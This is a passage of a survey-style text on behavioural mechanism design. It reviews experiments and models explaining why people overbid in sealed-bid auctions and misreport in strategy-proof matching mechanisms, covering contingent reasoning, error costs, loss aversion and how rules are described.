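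In the Berlin auctions, by contrast, just reading about a coming clock replay did not help bidders. The second player in the small game has only one event to think about, whereas bidders in an auction face many possible prices, and the description didn't specify which ones to consider.

### What formal models predict for private values

The best-known formal model of these errors is *cursed equilibrium*, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005. It describes people who underestimate how much other people's actions depend on their private information. A cursed player believes that, with probability χ, each of the other players acts without regard to his own information. The value of χ ranges from 0, where she reasons correctly, to 1, where she ignores the connection between actions and information.

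Niederle and Vespa illustrate the model with a common-value auction. Two bidders each receive a private signal between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The prize is worth the higher of the two signals to both of them, and the auction is a sealed-bid second-price auction. A bidder with signal x should bid x, but a cursed bidder bids

b(x) = (1 − χ)x + χE(max | x),

where E(max | x) is the average value of the prize given only her own signal. If her signal is 6, this average is 6.8, so she bids 6.8 if χ is 1 and 6.4 if χ is one half. She doesn't take into account that when she wins, the other signal is probably lower than hers.

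This model doesn't explain why people would do better when they move in turn. Shani Cohen and Li extended it to sequential games in 2022. In their *sequential cursed equilibrium*, people neglect what hypothetical events would reveal but draw correct conclusions from events they observe. This fits the voting results well, because subjects made the right inference from a split vote only when they could see it.

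With private values, however, neither version predicts a gap. The prize is worth the same to the bidder whatever her rivals know, so both terms in the formula equal her own value, and she bids that value for any χ. In a clock auction she observes more, but she learns nothing more about what the prize is worth to her. As in level-k models, she has no reason to bid anything else even if she misjudges her rivals.

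Mistaken beliefs about other bidders don't seem to explain all overbidding, even in common-value auctions. Niederle and Vespa describe an experiment by Ivanov, Levin and Niederle in which subjects bid against a computer that used their own earlier bids. Many still overbid about as much as before, even though they knew the computer's strategy. They may have been unable to work out the best response to it.

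To explain errors with private values, a model has to assume that people misjudge the consequences of their own options. Li's model assumes they can't compare the outcomes of two bids case by case. Evan Piermont's model, in which people don't always recognise that one hypothesis implies another, could explain these errors in a similar way. A bidder with a value of 50 might know that bidding 60 wins more often than bidding 50, but not see that every additional win would cost her more than 50.

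### How much of the gap this can explain

Failures of contingent reasoning very likely cause some of the errors in direct mechanisms. The best evidence is Esponda and Vespa's small auction, where overbidding fell by more than half even though there was nothing to infer from the rival and nobody bid step by step. This explanation also fits the finding from Berlin that live bidding added little once people had some practice. People may need a reason to think about the right event, and a live clock is only one way to provide it.

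The company task suggests why sealed bidders might think that a higher bid costs them nothing. Like a buyer who thinks only of the good firm, they may picture winning at a low price and overlook the possibility of paying more than the item is worth to them. No experiment described here tests this directly.

It is harder to say how much of the gap in ordinary auctions this explains. In the small auction, only one rival bid mattered, and the contingent question reduced the task to a choice between $3 and $1. Li's bidders could choose among hundreds of bids, and the event that matters depends on which two bids they compare. An experimenter couldn't point out one event without giving away most of the answer.

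The effects of practice also differ. Voters who had seen the computers' votes for 93 rounds did no better than inexperienced ones when those votes were hidden, but bidders in the Berlin sealed-bid auctions improved after watching clock replays. Feedback may explain the difference, because the bidders saw how each of their bids turned out and the voters got no feedback until the end. Either way, knowing that people have difficulty with hypothetical events isn't enough to predict when they will learn to overcome it.

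If a general inability to reason about contingencies caused all these errors, the same people should make them in different tasks. Esponda and Vespa gave 119 subjects ten variants each of the auction and the vote. The correlation between avoiding mistakes in one task and avoiding them in the other was about 0.4 in the contingent presentation but only about 0.2 in the ordinary one. The mistakes that contingent questions remove therefore seem to depend a good deal on the task.

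There is less direct evidence on ranked lists, but one experiment comes close to a direct test. Niederle and Vespa report that Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman let subjects apply to two of three colleges, which were worth $10, $5 and $2.50. Admission depended on a single test score, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. The first college required at least 50, the second required at least 45, and the third admitted everyone.

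About half of the subjects applied to the first two colleges. But adding the second college to the first helps only applicants who score between 45 and 49, which happens 5 percent of the time. Adding the third helps everyone the first rejects, which is half of all applicants. Applying to the first and third colleges earns $6.25 on average, compared with $5.25 for the first two, and is safer. When subjects saw the resulting chances and prizes directly, they preferred the safer combination.

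These applicants may not have considered what their second choice would be worth if the first college rejected them. They may also have treated the two admission decisions as unrelated, a mistake about probabilities that a reminder about the shared test could correct. Emphasising the possibility of rejection helped somewhat. Anyone submitting a ranked list has to consider a similar case, since a lower entry matters only if the higher ones are unavailable, but a person picking in turn does not.

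## Incentives and preferences as explanations

Explanations based on contingent reasoning assume that people want to earn as much as they can but fail to see how. Two other accounts change that assumption. One is that people misbid in sealed-bid auctions because a wrong bid usually costs them very little. The other is that some apparent mistakes are deliberate, because people also care about things like avoiding disappointment or beating a rival.

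### What a wrong bid costs

Suppose a bidder values the prize at 50, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be any whole number from 41 to 60. If her bid is at least as high as the rival's, she wins and pays the rival's bid. Her average earnings are as follows.

| Her bid | 45 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.25 | 2.10 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

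The economist Glenn Harrison pointed out in 1989 that payoffs in first-price auctions are nearly flat around the best bid. If the best bid is 50, for example, a bid of 48 or 52 earns almost as much. Because these visible errors lose bidders so little money, they are weak evidence against a theory that assumes bidders care about money.

In the Berlin auctions, too, payoffs were flat and fairly symmetric near the bidder's value. Further from it, overbidding cost much more than underbidding. Flat payoffs can therefore explain why sealed bids were scattered around the value, but not why so many were too high.

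A clock auction changes when a bidder faces the cost of staying in too long. Suppose she considers staying in at 58, where winning would lose her 8. Before the auction, the chance that her last rival will quit at exactly 58 is 1 in 20, so the expected cost is 0.40. If the clock has reached 58 and the rival is still in, the rival can quit only at 58, 59 or 60. The chance of winning at 58 is then 1 in 3, and the expected cost is 2.67.

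The two figures are consistent because the clock gets that far in only 3 of 20 auctions, and 2.67 × 0.15 = 0.40. Someone who calculates correctly would therefore choose the same limit in both formats. But if people make fewer errors when errors cost more, they should overbid less in a clock auction, even if they understand it no better.

### Do clock bidders respond to the higher cost?

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested this with a statistical model of the Berlin bids. If a bidder is an amount *a* above her value, the model sets the cost of staying in for one more step at

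a × s(a) / S(a)^β,

where s(a) is the probability that her strongest rival quits at exactly that price, and S(a) is the probability that the rival gets at least that far. The parameter β measures how well she takes into account that the auction has already reached this price. In the example, the cost is 8 × 0.05 / 0.15^β. This is 0.40 if β is 0, 1.03 if β is one half, and 2.67 if β is 1.

The model also includes a weight on money, which sets how strongly such costs influence her, and two weights on dominance. Beyond the effect of the money at stake, one dominance weight makes her more likely to stay in while the price is below her value, and the other makes her more likely to leave once the price is above it. If all the weights were zero, she would be equally likely to stay or leave at each step. For the plain sealed bid, the model instead has her compare all possible bids at once.

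The estimates for rounds 4 to 10 of the standard auctions were as follows.

| Format | Weight on money | Weight on dominance, below value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sealed bid | 0.72 | 2.14 |
| Sealed bid with blind replay | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| Sealed bid with full replay | 1.59 | 2.40 |
| Blind live clock | 0.68 | 2.45 |
| Full live clock | 0 | 4.88 |

The weights on money don't differ significantly between formats. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that money mattered in all of them after the first three rounds. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 0 for the full live clock, although this estimate is very imprecise. The dominance weight below value is clearly larger on that clock. If money is ignored, a dominance weight of 2.45 means that a bidder below her value stays in 92 percent of the time at each step, and a weight of 4.88 raises this to more than 99 percent.

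The weight on dominance was zero for bids above value in every format. People seem to have recognised that bidding below value was a mistake, but not that bidding above it was too. With payoffs nearly symmetric around the value, this explains why plain sealed bids drifted upwards.

The estimate of β was also zero, even on the live clocks. Bidders who had passed their value behaved as though winning at the next step was still as unlikely as it had seemed at the start. This is evidence against the idea that a clock works by making people feel the higher cost. However, the standard errors for β in the separate formats ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, so a moderate response remains possible. Few clock bidders passed their values, and those who did were probably among the most confused.

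Another possible reason clock bidders seldom go far above their values, according to the model, is simply that they have many chances to quit. If the cost of staying seems small and a bidder has no other reason to leave, she is about equally likely to stay or leave at each step, so she has only about a 6 percent chance of staying in for four steps.

### Raising and lowering the penalty

A more direct test of the role of incentives changes the cost of overbidding without changing the dominant strategy. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017) did this in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* by multiplying any losses by 0.1, 1 or 20. A bidder who bids her value never loses money, so she can ignore the multiplier if she understands why that bid is best.

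In the experiment, 150 subjects at Ohio State University bid in 60 paid sealed-bid second-price auctions with three or six bidders. The computer drew their values independently between 0 and 100. In a three-bidder auction where the others bid their values, a bidder with a value of 50 who bids 55 loses about 0.13 points on average. Multiplying losses by 20 raises this to 2.7 points, and multiplying them by 0.1 reduces it to almost nothing.

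The table shows how far bids were above values on average.

| Bidders and order of multipliers | Losses × 0.1 | Normal losses | Losses × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bidders: 1, 0.1, 20 | 7.46 | 2.79 | 1.07 |
| Six bidders: 1, 0.1, 20 | 7.54 | 4.07 | 0.43 |
| Three bidders: 1, 20, 0.1 | 4.62 | 4.04 | 2.32 |
| Three bidders: 20, 1, 0.1 | 5.64 | 2.37 | 1.13 |

People overbid more when a multiplier made losses smaller and less when it made them larger. They responded as soon as the multiplier changed, before they could have learned from losses at the new rate. Losses were rare in any case. With three bidders and losses at the normal rate, the winner lost money in only about 5 percent of auctions in the first set of sessions.

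The last row should be read with some caution because ten of the 51 subjects in those sessions went bankrupt, nearly all of them in the first ten rounds, when losses were multiplied by twenty. They could not bid again, so the later averages come from more careful or luckier bidders. This problem affects the first two rows much less because the severe penalty came last.

Under the severe penalty, overbidding fell but underbidding became more common, so people had not learned the dominant strategy. Georganas and colleagues suggest that bidders weigh a better chance of winning against the risk of a loss, but overestimate that chance or underestimate that risk. Weighing the two works reasonably well in many real situations, where dominant strategies are rare.

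If clock bidders reason in the same way and leave on time only because staying is expensive, their behaviour should also depend on the size of the penalty. Cutting losses to a tenth would reduce the expected cost of staying at 58 from 2.67 to 0.27, less than the 0.40 a sealed bidder faces with normal losses. But McGee and Levin (2019) found that bidding hardly changed when they changed the payoffs in English auctions (*How obvious is the dominant strategy in an English Auction?*).

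McGee and Levin's result is good evidence that the clock auction does more than raise the cost of an error. It fits Li's theory, in which clock bidders recognise the right choice and so don't need to weigh the costs. It also fits the Berlin estimates, in which clock bidders seldom go far above their values even though they give little weight to the cost of doing so.

### Avoiding disappointment

A participant who submits a list may have a reason to rank a smaller prize first, because ranking the largest prize first raises her hopes and she may be disappointed. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, apply this idea to Li's serial dictatorship. They assume that people compare what they get with what they expected, and that falling short of expectations hurts more than exceeding them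 by the same amount pleases.

Suppose that a participant who ranks the top prize first wins it with probability p and otherwise gets the second prize. If she ranks the second prize first, she is certain to get it. The top prize is worth d more. Ranking it first has three effects:

- It raises her average winnings by p × d. In the model this counts twice, once as money and once as good news when she submits the list, so it is worth 2pd.
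- If she wins, she is pleasantly surprised, because there was a 1 − p chance of getting d less. On average this adds p(1 − p)d.
- If she fails, she feels the loss of a p chance at d more. If a loss hurts λ times as much as an equal gain pleases, this costs her λp(1 − p)d on average.

In total, ranking the top prize first is worth 2pd − (λ − 1)p(1 − p)d more than ranking the second prize first. Dividing by 2pd and writing L for (λ − 1)/2, the extra weight on losses, leaves 1 − L(1 − p). She therefore does better by misreporting whenever

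L(1 − p) > 1.

For example, suppose the prizes are $1.25 and $1.00 and L is 1.5, so that losses hurt four times as much as gains please.

| Chance of the top prize | Average prize, truthful list | Cost of possible disappointment | Net value | Second prize for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1.05 | $0.06 | $0.99 | $1.00 |
| 0.5 | $1.125 | $0.094 | $1.03 | $1.00 |

She prefers to give up a 20 percent chance of the top prize, but she ranks truthfully when the chance is 50 percent. If L is 1 or less, meaning λ is 3 or less, she should always rank sums of money truthfully.

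Picking in turn removes the motive to misreport, because when she chooses, she knows which prizes are left and can have any of them for certain. In the formula, p is 1, so L(1 − p) is zero however much she hates losses. This explanation therefore predicts a gap between lists and picks without assuming that anyone has trouble with contingent reasoning.

Aversion to disappointment may also explain why, in Bó and Hakimov's serial dictatorship, picking objects instead of ranking them made subjects much more truthful only when they could not lose what they had picked. Subjects who might lose an object after picking it could still be disappointed.

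### How well disappointment fits the lists

In Li's experiment, a subject with a priority score of 10 had an 86 percent chance of going first, and one with a score of 1 had an 86 percent chance of going last. Dreyfuss and colleagues predict that strongly loss-averse subjects will rank smaller prizes first as their scores fall. The table shows what subjects in the ten-round experiment did at three of the scores.

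| List | Score 10 | Score 5 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 91% | 55% | 61% |
| Largest prize first, others misordered | 3% | 7% | 4% |
| Second prize first | 4% | 17% | 2% |
| Third prize first | 0% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest prize first | 3% | 9% | 21% |

The errors roughly follow the predicted pattern. Putting the smallest prize first is the most costly mistake at any score, yet more than half of the wrong lists at a score of 1 did this, compared with the 26 percent expected if subjects chose randomly among the 23 wrong lists. Simulated random errors did not reproduce the overall pattern, even when they were as frequent at each score as the real errors.

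The pattern also persisted with practice. Estimated loss aversion was slightly higher in the last five rounds than in the first five, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This persistence is consistent with people choosing deliberately, but also with the feedback teaching them little.

Overall, Dreyfuss and colleagues estimate λ at 1.98, and at 2.18 in Li's separate one-round experiment. The observed lists are more than ten million times as likely with λ at 1.98 as in a model with random errors but no loss aversion. But a λ of about 2 gives an L of only about 0.5, at which the model implies that the average subject would not deliberately misreport at all.

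The explanation therefore depends on differences between people. For the 44 subjects who misreported at least once, Dreyfuss and colleagues estimate an average λ of 2.71 with a standard deviation of 2.51. If λ is normally distributed, as they assume, it is above 3 for about 45 percent of this group, or 28 percent of all subjects. This minority could have submitted many of the wrong lists, but with only ten choices per person, the individual estimates are too noisy to identify them.

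Loss-averse subjects should misreport most often when they have the lowest score, but in the one-round experiment 12 of the 13 subjects with that score were truthful. Although this group is small, the theory makes its clearest prediction about it.

Subjects might instead have believed that ranking a prize first makes it easier to get, as it does under some school-choice rules that are not strategy-proof. They would then have put a prize they had a realistic chance of winning first. Dreyfuss and colleagues reply that this can't explain why anyone would put the smallest prize first, especially when it is worth nothing. When it was $0, 11 percent of lists still put it first. This is a good argument against that misunderstanding, but not against every kind of confusion. People may also have been careless, since at a score of 1, putting the smallest prize first typically costs only about 4 cents.

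### Schools and scholarships

Disappointment may matter more for schools than for sums of money. Someone who expects $1.00 and gets $1.25 has lost nothing, but a student who expects to attend one school and gets into another may feel she has lost the first, even if she prefers the second. Dreyfuss and colleagues show that less loss aversion is then needed to produce misreporting. If a student has a 50 percent chance of getting into her preferred school and is certain to get into another, a λ of 3 will lead her to rank the certain one first unless the preferred school is worth at least three times as much to her.

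Some applicants make choices that are hard to explain by their taste in schools. In several countries, applicants can list the same programme with and without funding. In the studies that Dreyfuss and colleagues review, 19 to 35 percent of lists with at least one programme that offered funding either omitted a funded place or ranked it below the same place without funding. In Hungary, 12 to 19 percent of these choices cost the applicant money, about $3,000 to $3,500 each.

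Applicants with a lower chance of funding left out a funded place more often. When a Hungarian reform made funding harder to get in some fields, more applicants in those fields did this, so the pattern doesn't just reflect differences in ability. Loss aversion predicts this rise. But applicants with a small chance of funding also lose less on average by leaving a funded place out, so they may have been less careful. Dreyfuss and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by making funding less likely but generous enough to keep its expected value the same. Carelessness should then stay the same, while loss-averse applicants should give up funding more often.

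Loss aversion could also make an allocation rule less fair. According to the theoretical paper *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022), students who are more loss-averse or less confident than their peers get worse places, even under rules that would produce stable or efficient assignments if everyone reported truthfully.

### Why this doesn't explain overbidding for money

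Loss aversion explains much less in the auctions where experimenters measured the gap. The prizes were sums of money, so a bidder can subtract the price from the prize and think only about her profit. If she bids above her value, the only extra auctions she wins are ones in which she loses money. This makes her profit lower on average and more variable, which a loss-averse bidder dislikes even more than others do. At most, loss aversion could explain why some people bid too low, to avoid getting their hopes up.

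Real objects differ from money prizes because a bidder can feel the loss of a painting separately from the loss of money. *Loss aversion and competition in Vickrey auctions* predicts that the number of bidders affects bids for real objects but not bids for prizes with assigned money values. In the theory in *English Versus Vickrey Auctions With Loss-Averse Bidders* (von Wangenheim, 2021), bidders revise their expectations as a clock auction proceeds, and the sealed-bid auction brings in more revenue than the clock auction even with private values. This revenue difference matches the direction of the laboratory gap, but this kind of loss aversion can't be the main cause because the gap also appears with money prizes.

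### Joy of winning and spite

A bidder might also bid above her value because she enjoys winning. If her value is 50 and winning is worth an extra 3 to her whatever the price, she should bid 53, and doing so is not a mistake. But, as Kagel and Levin pointed out, the same preference should also make her stay in a clock auction after the price passes her value.

Changing the penalty for losses also tests whether joy of winning explains overbidding. If losses count only a tenth as much, a bidder who gets a fixed pleasure worth 3 from winning should bid 30 above her value. In the first row of Georganas and colleagues' results, people overbid by 2.79 on average with normal losses. If joy of winning caused this, they should have overbid by about 24 when losses counted a tenth as much, even allowing for the maximum bid of 100, and by 0.14 when losses counted twenty times as much. They overbid by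 7.46 and 1.07 instead. A fixed joy of winning therefore predicts too strong a response, although a version with random errors fitted the sealed bids slightly better overall than the researchers' own model.

Spite, the wish to make the winner pay more, should mainly affect bidders with low values, but Kagel and Levin found no such pattern. In an experiment David Cooper and Hanming Fang published in 2008, subjects could buy imprecise information about a rival's value. According to Georganas and colleagues, subjects who knew their own value was well below the rival's overbid by more than those with values close to the rival's, who risked winning at a loss.

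Cooper and Fang concluded that limited rationality contributed more to overbidding than spite or joy of winning. Subjects who bought information about their rival's value were more likely to overbid, although the information was useless for choosing the best bid. Those who didn't buy it behaved much as the theory predicts. Georganas and colleagues also found little sign of spite in their data, where only 12 of the 867 bids between 95 and 100 came from bidders with values in the bottom quarter of the range.

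Social preferences are even less convincing if they also have to explain the wrong lists in Li's experiment, where any money that one subject gave up went to the others. A spiteful subject might bid high in an auction, but she would not give up money by submitting a wrong list. Generosity could explain the wrong lists, but a generous subject should bid low in an auction to leave the winner a larger profit. It is also unclear why she would stop being generous when subjects pick in turn.

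### When the format changes what people want

In the auctions discussed so far, the experimenter set the value of the prize. In *How the Auction Design Influences Procurement Prices*, Ehrhart and Ott (2019) had bidders decide the value for themselves. Each of three bidders owned a lottery ticket and competed to sell it in a procurement auction, where the buyer takes the lowest offer. The winner sold her ticket at the auction price. The other two kept theirs and received the lottery payouts, which for one bidder could be anything from 112 to 312.

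A bidder's dominant strategy is to sell at any price above the one at which she is indifferent between selling and keeping the ticket. That price depends on her attitude to risk, so there is no single correct bid. Ehrhart and Ott compared four formats, each with 36 subjects who took part in one auction:

- In the sealed-bid format, each bidder named her lowest acceptable price, and the lowest bidder sold at the second-lowest bid.
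- In the basic descending clock, the price fell in steps until only one bidder was still willing to sell.
- The third format was a descending clock that also named a current leader at each price, chosen at random from the bidders who had accepted it. If nobody else accepted the next price, the leader sold.
- In the fourth format, the first bidder to accept each price became the leader.

Average prices fell from each format to the next and were 13 percent lower in the last format than in the first. The largest drop came with the first format that identified a leading bidder.

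Ehrhart and Ott attribute this to people usually asking more for something they own than they would pay to get it. A sealed bidder thinks of the ticket as hers and wants to be compensated for giving it up. As a clock auction proceeds, and especially when she is leading, she begins to think of the ticket as sold. Keeping it then feels like giving up the money, so she accepts a lower price. In support of this explanation, people in sealed-bid auctions bid more, relative to the ticket's average payout, when selling than when buying.

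With only 12 auctions per format, the size of the effect is uncertain. In the last format, bidders raced to accept first, which may also have led them to act hastily. But the three clocks gave bidders the same dominant strategy, so a theory based only on whether that strategy is obvious would not predict the differences between them.

The sealed bids in this experiment are also hard to explain by joy of winning or spite. A seller who enjoys winning would ask too little, because a low offer is more likely to win, and a seller who wants to reduce the winner's profit would also ask too little. Ehrhart and Ott found that sellers asked too much, and they cite an earlier procurement experiment with the same result.

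This also complicates Kagel, Harstad and Levin's explanation for overbidding, because sellers should be as tempted to lower their offers as buyers are to raise their bids. The comparison is not exact, because the tickets were risky and their owners may have been reluctant to part with them. Still, it suggests that the usual upward error in sealed bids may not carry over to auctions where people sell.

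### Which errors could be choices

Loss aversion provides the best case for treating apparent errors as deliberate choices, but only when people with poor prospects rank a prize or school they expect to get above one they will probably miss. It doesn't explain wrong rankings by people who are almost sure to go first, or bids above an assigned money value. Joy of winning could explain some of those high bids as choices, but not why the same people would stop overbidding in a clock auction.

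When a prize has no assigned value, people may bid differently in two auction formats without making an error in either, because what they want may depend on how the auction presents the sale. The cost-of-errors account, by contrast, still treats misreports as mistakes, although it can be reasonable to put little effort into avoiding mistakes that cost little.

Asking people about their choices can help separate preferences from slips. In an experiment by Doron Sonsino that Dreyfuss and colleagues describe, 27 percent of subjects at least once valued a lottery between two gift certificates at less than the worse certificate. When asked later, 34 subjects admitted doing so. Of these, 22 said they disliked lotteries, and only 6 blamed noise or distraction.

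Even a deliberate choice may leave a person worse off. Dreyfuss and colleagues think people probably give disappointment too much weight because they expect it to last longer than it does. A student who gives up a small chance at a better school to avoid a week of disappointment may understand the rule and still regret her list.

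## What participants are told and what they are asked

A bidder may misbid because she has misunderstood the auction's rules. If she thinks she will pay her own bid, for example, she can reason correctly about every case and still bid the wrong amount. If such misunderstandings cause much of the gap, organisers might narrow it by changing the instructions or the wording of the question, while keeping the direct mechanism.

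### Pricing a card worth two dollars

The best-known evidence for misreading comes from the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which economists use to measure what an object is worth to someone. The owner names the lowest price at which she would sell, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as hers, and otherwise keeps the object. Her number affects whether she sells but not how much she receives, so naming her true value is a dominant strategy. In effect, she is in a second-price auction against one random bid.

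In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (2012; journal version 2014), Cason and Plott used this procedure to buy back a card that subjects could exchange for $2 in cash. Any price other than $2 was therefore a mistake. Zhang reports that five in six subjects mispriced the card on their first decision. Cason and Plott concluded that some subjects had misunderstood the rules. The prices were consistent with many subjects believing they were in a first-price procedure, in which a seller receives the price she names.

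A made-up example shows how this misreading would affect prices. Suppose the drawn price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6.

| Price she names | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings under the actual rule | $3.25 | $3.33 | $3.25 | $3.00 |
| Average earnings if she received her own price | $1.17 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $2.67 |

A seller who expects to be paid her own asking price sees no profit in asking $2 for a card worth $2, so she asks for $4. Under the actual rule, asking $4 instead of $2 costs her only 33 cents on average. If drawn prices could go up to $10, she would ask for $6, although someone who understood the procedure would ask for $2 whatever the range.

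Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the mispricing, then ran four treatments to test how much this misreading could explain. The misreading that fitted prices in the original procedure could not also explain choices in closely related ones. Many people clearly make mistakes in this task, but it is less clear that they have one particular wrong rule in mind.

The other reply concerns the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Cason and Plott had suggested that mistakes about the rules can look like unusual preferences. But *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) reports a robust endowment effect even among subjects who correctly priced an item of known cash value and could calculate the payoffs from their choices. The high asking prices in Ehrhart and Ott's lottery-ticket auctions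 may therefore reflect sellers' preferences, even if some sellers also misread the rules.

In auctions where people buy, mistaking the rules for first-price ones does not explain why sealed bidders usually end up bidding too high. A buyer who expects to pay her own bid should bid below her value, as nearly all of Kagel and Levin's first-price bidders did. That mistake could explain why bids in Berlin started low. Mistaking the auction for a third-price one would raise bids, but few people can have that rule in mind.

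### One number, a list or a clock

Experimenters can run the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure without asking the seller for a number. In the price-list version, she sees a table of possible prices and marks for each one whether she would sell or keep the object. The experimenter then draws one of the prices and carries out her choice at that price. In the row for $1.50, the owner of the $2 card chooses between $1.50 and $2. The seller can't easily confuse this with a first-price rule, because she never names a price she might expect to receive.

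In a clock version, the price could start at $6 and fall until it reached a level drawn in advance. If the seller had not yet dropped out, she would sell at that price. Dropping out at $2 would be obviously dominant, because at any higher price dropping out would give her $2 and staying in would give her at least that much.

The price list doesn't have this property. A participant completes the whole table before she knows which row counts, so she might earn only $2 with a truthful table and $6 with an untruthful one. Li's theory therefore predicts that the clock will help but gives no reason to expect the list to. If people mainly need to consider one price at a time, both should help. The low bids on Harstad's price lists are a reason for some caution about this second prediction.

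### Describing a rule by the choices it leaves

An organiser could instead keep the single report and explain the rule better. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, propose explaining it to one participant at a time in two steps:

- The reports of everyone else determine a *menu*, the set of outcomes she could get.
- She receives whichever outcome on the menu is best for her according to her own report.

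This *menu description* makes it easy to prove that she should be truthful. Her report can't change the menu, and a truthful report gets her the best thing on it. Every strategy-proof mechanism has such a description, although some are very complicated.

In the menu description of a second-price auction, participants read that the other bidders' highest bid sets their "price to win", and that they buy at this price if their own bid is higher.

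Gonczarowski and colleagues also tested *median voting*, in which three people vote for candidates arranged on a line and the middle vote wins. In the menu description, a voter reads that she can obtain either of the candidates the other two voted for or any candidate between them, and that whichever of these is closest to her own vote will win. If the others vote for candidates 3 and 7, a voter who likes 5 best gets 5 by voting for it. A voter who likes 9 best gets 7, and voting for 10 would not help her.

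In the experiment, 80 percent of votes were truthful with the menu description and 70 percent with the usual one. The difference was significant, with 100 subjects in each group. In the second-price auction with five bidders, the description made no difference.

The menu description may even have confused some bidders. One comprehension question gave subjects their bid and asked what they would pay if they won. Eighteen subjects who had read the menu description answered with their own bid, compared with eight who had read the usual description. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the menu description was meant to prevent this misreading.

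Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their two auction descriptions were too similar. The menu description of the auction mostly swaps the order of two sentences, whereas the menu description of median voting describes a different calculation. They also found that voters who understood the menu description were much more likely to be truthful than those who didn't, but found no such difference for the usual description.

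These results don't fit well with a simple version of the obviousness theory. A menu description presents the mechanism to a participant as if the others had already acted and she were choosing from what is left. Gonczarowski and colleagues point out that this procedure is obviously strategy-proof for her. Yet the description didn't help in the auction, where running an actual clock does help. It did help in median voting, even though organisers could not run a version of that mechanism that is obviously strategy-proof for everyone.

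### Five ways to explain deferred acceptance

A student's menu is harder to find in deferred acceptance. Gonczarowski and colleagues show that one can calculate it by leaving her out and letting the schools make offers to all the other students. She can then have any school that is left empty or that gives her higher priority than the student it ended up with.

In the market with Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ana's menu is Y and Z. With Ana left out, X and Y first make offers to Cleo, and Z makes one to Ben. Cleo keeps Y, so X makes an offer to Ben, who leaves Z for X. Z then makes an offer to Cleo, who refuses. Ana can't have X, because it gives Ben higher priority than her. She can have Y, which gives her higher priority than Cleo, and Z, which is empty. Her truthful list gets her Y, as it did when the students applied to the schools.

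In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested five explanations on 542 people, who were Cornell students or online participants in the United States. Each person ranked four prizes in ten paid rounds, competing against three computer players. Every round used deferred acceptance, and only the explanation and training beforehand differed between groups. Afterwards, participants answered 18 questions about strategy-proofness. In one, they saw what someone had won with one list and judged whether she could have won prize A by ranking it first instead.

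| What the explanation covered | Score on strategy-proofness | Truthful lists |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| The usual procedure, in full | 56% | 56% |
| The menu procedure, in full | 58% | 50% |
| Only that her list can't affect her menu and gets her the best prize on it | 71% | 59% |
| Only a textbook definition of strategy-proofness, in everyday words | 62% | 53% |

Most people who learned the usual procedure could carry it out. In the last training task, 76 percent worked out their own prize correctly on the first attempt. Yet they scored hardly better on strategy-proofness than people who had learned almost nothing. Bó and Hakimov similarly found that, among subjects who submitted lists, working out an assignment by hand did not predict truthful play. Trouble following the rules is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people misreport under deferred acceptance.

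The menu idea worked best as a two-step outline, without the details of how to calculate the menu. Learning those details was harder than learning the usual procedure, and participants who learned them scored 13 percentage points lower than those who learned only the outline.

Subjects who got the outline scored 17 points higher on the test of understanding than those who got almost no explanation, but their share of truthful lists was only 11 points higher, and the distribution of that share across subjects differed little between explanations. Subjects who scored below about 75 percent were truthful roughly half the time, whatever their exact score, while most of those above that level were truthful 80 to 100 percent of the time. This suggests that people need to understand the property well before they act on it. But the test came after the paid rounds, and careful people may do better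 at both, so the pattern doesn't prove that understanding caused the truthful play.

### Advising people to be truthful

None of these five explanations included a recommended ranking. An organiser could also tell people they can't do better than to report truthfully. Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov tested such advice in a field experiment with top trading cycles, and Masuda and colleagues tested it in auctions. According to Gonczarowski and colleagues, people who know that a mechanism is strategy-proof still misreport, though somewhat less often.

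The improvement suggests that some people would report truthfully if they knew it was best for them. The remaining errors are harder to interpret. A loss-averse student might understand the advice and still avoid a school that will probably reject her, while another student might not believe the organiser.

People can also follow advice without understanding why it is right. This is not a problem for a school board that wants honest lists, but it makes advice a poor test of whether contingent reasoning causes the gap.

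### One step up or down

Zhang offers a different account, in which people can find the dominant strategy by comparing each option with its neighbours, and a clock helps by prompting these comparisons.

The bidder in the earlier example values the prize at $3.50. Bids are in whole dollars, and a tie for the highest bid means no sale. Her earnings are as follows.

| Her bid | Highest rival bid $3 | Highest rival bid $4 | Highest rival bid $5 | Highest rival bid $6 |
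|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| $7 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 | −2.50 |

Bids of $4 and $7 give different results in three cases, but bids a dollar apart differ in only one. Bids of $3 and $4, for example, differ only if the highest rival bid is $3, and bids of $4 and $5 only if it is $4. Raising a bid from *b* to *b* + 1 changes her earnings only if the highest rival bid is exactly *b*, and the change is her value minus *b*. She should therefore go up a dollar if her bid is below her value, and come down a dollar if the next bid down is still above it. From $7 she would move to $6, then $5, then $4, considering one case each time.

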